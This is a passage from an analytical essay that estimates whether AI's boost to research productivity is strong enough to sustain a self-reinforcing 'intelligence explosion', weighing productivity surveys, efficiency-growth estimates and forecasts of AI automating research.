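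Cunningham and colleagues had no direct measurement of that gain, so they estimated it from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. That works out to a gain of 9 percent per point, well short of the 15 percent threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the whole period.

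Fourfold is probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4-fold to twofold, which would make the loop even weaker. But the threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and they list others of up to tenfold. The next table shows how the result changes across these estimates if research effort still triples every year.

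| Yearly growth in efficiency | Gain needed per index point | Strength of the loop if AI quadrupled productivity | Strength if AI doubled productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The loop sustains itself only under the highest estimates of both efficiency growth and productivity. It therefore seems more likely than not that the loop is still too weak, but this conclusion isn't secure. Chan and colleagues also say that AI has not yet reached the threshold, but they cite an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' paper, so their finding isn't independent.

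The loop appears to be getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since early 2025 probably understates what each new point adds today. In comparisons of research decisions, Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. AI may help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. But a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Once such gains run out, progress depends on the parts of research that AI speeds up least. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt", which resembles Hanson's short-lived storms.

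### How far the causal reply succeeds

Armstrong's method of imagining different histories shows that the reply removes the need for a pattern running through history. If farming had begun five thousand years later, the condition λ > β would be the same, and so would the forecast for machines that do their own research. If ideas in AI became harder to find twice as fast, the outcome and the forecast would both change. What Hanson and Kurzweil measure lacks this connection to what they predict.

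The causal argument still relies on extrapolation, though over a shorter span. Ho and Whitfill estimated λ and β from a period when people did nearly all the research. An explosion would involve a workforce equivalent to millions of researchers, with far less growth in computing power. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have mostly tested such models against growth of a few percent a year. A value of r that held for thousands of human researchers may not hold for millions of artificial ones, which might run out of useful work to do in parallel.

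The condition also doesn't give a date, because it only describes what happens after machines take over the research. When they will do so requires a separate forecast. Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate research projects that take months by about mid-2028, but they base this on extending METR's trend in task length. In August 2025, forecasters gave an 8 to 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines better algorithms with more hardware, would triple by 2029. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in May 2026 that there was a 60 percent chance of an AI system that could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, and a system could build its successor without setting off an explosion.

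An explosion in AI research could also leave much of the world unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. The narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones if progress in other fields depended on data from slow experiments in laboratories or hospitals. Mathematics and software might change radically in a few years while medicine and construction improved only gradually. That would be remarkable, but it would not be a rupture in all of human history. People could also choose to stop the process, which Hutter considered the most likely obstacle to a singularity, though not a very likely one.

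The biggest gap in the evidence is the second of Cunningham and colleagues' three quantities, the extra research that a more capable system makes possible. Neither economic history nor the record of chip improvements can supply it. AI companies could measure it by giving some research teams a newer model than others and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask for such tests, and for figures on how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI systems.
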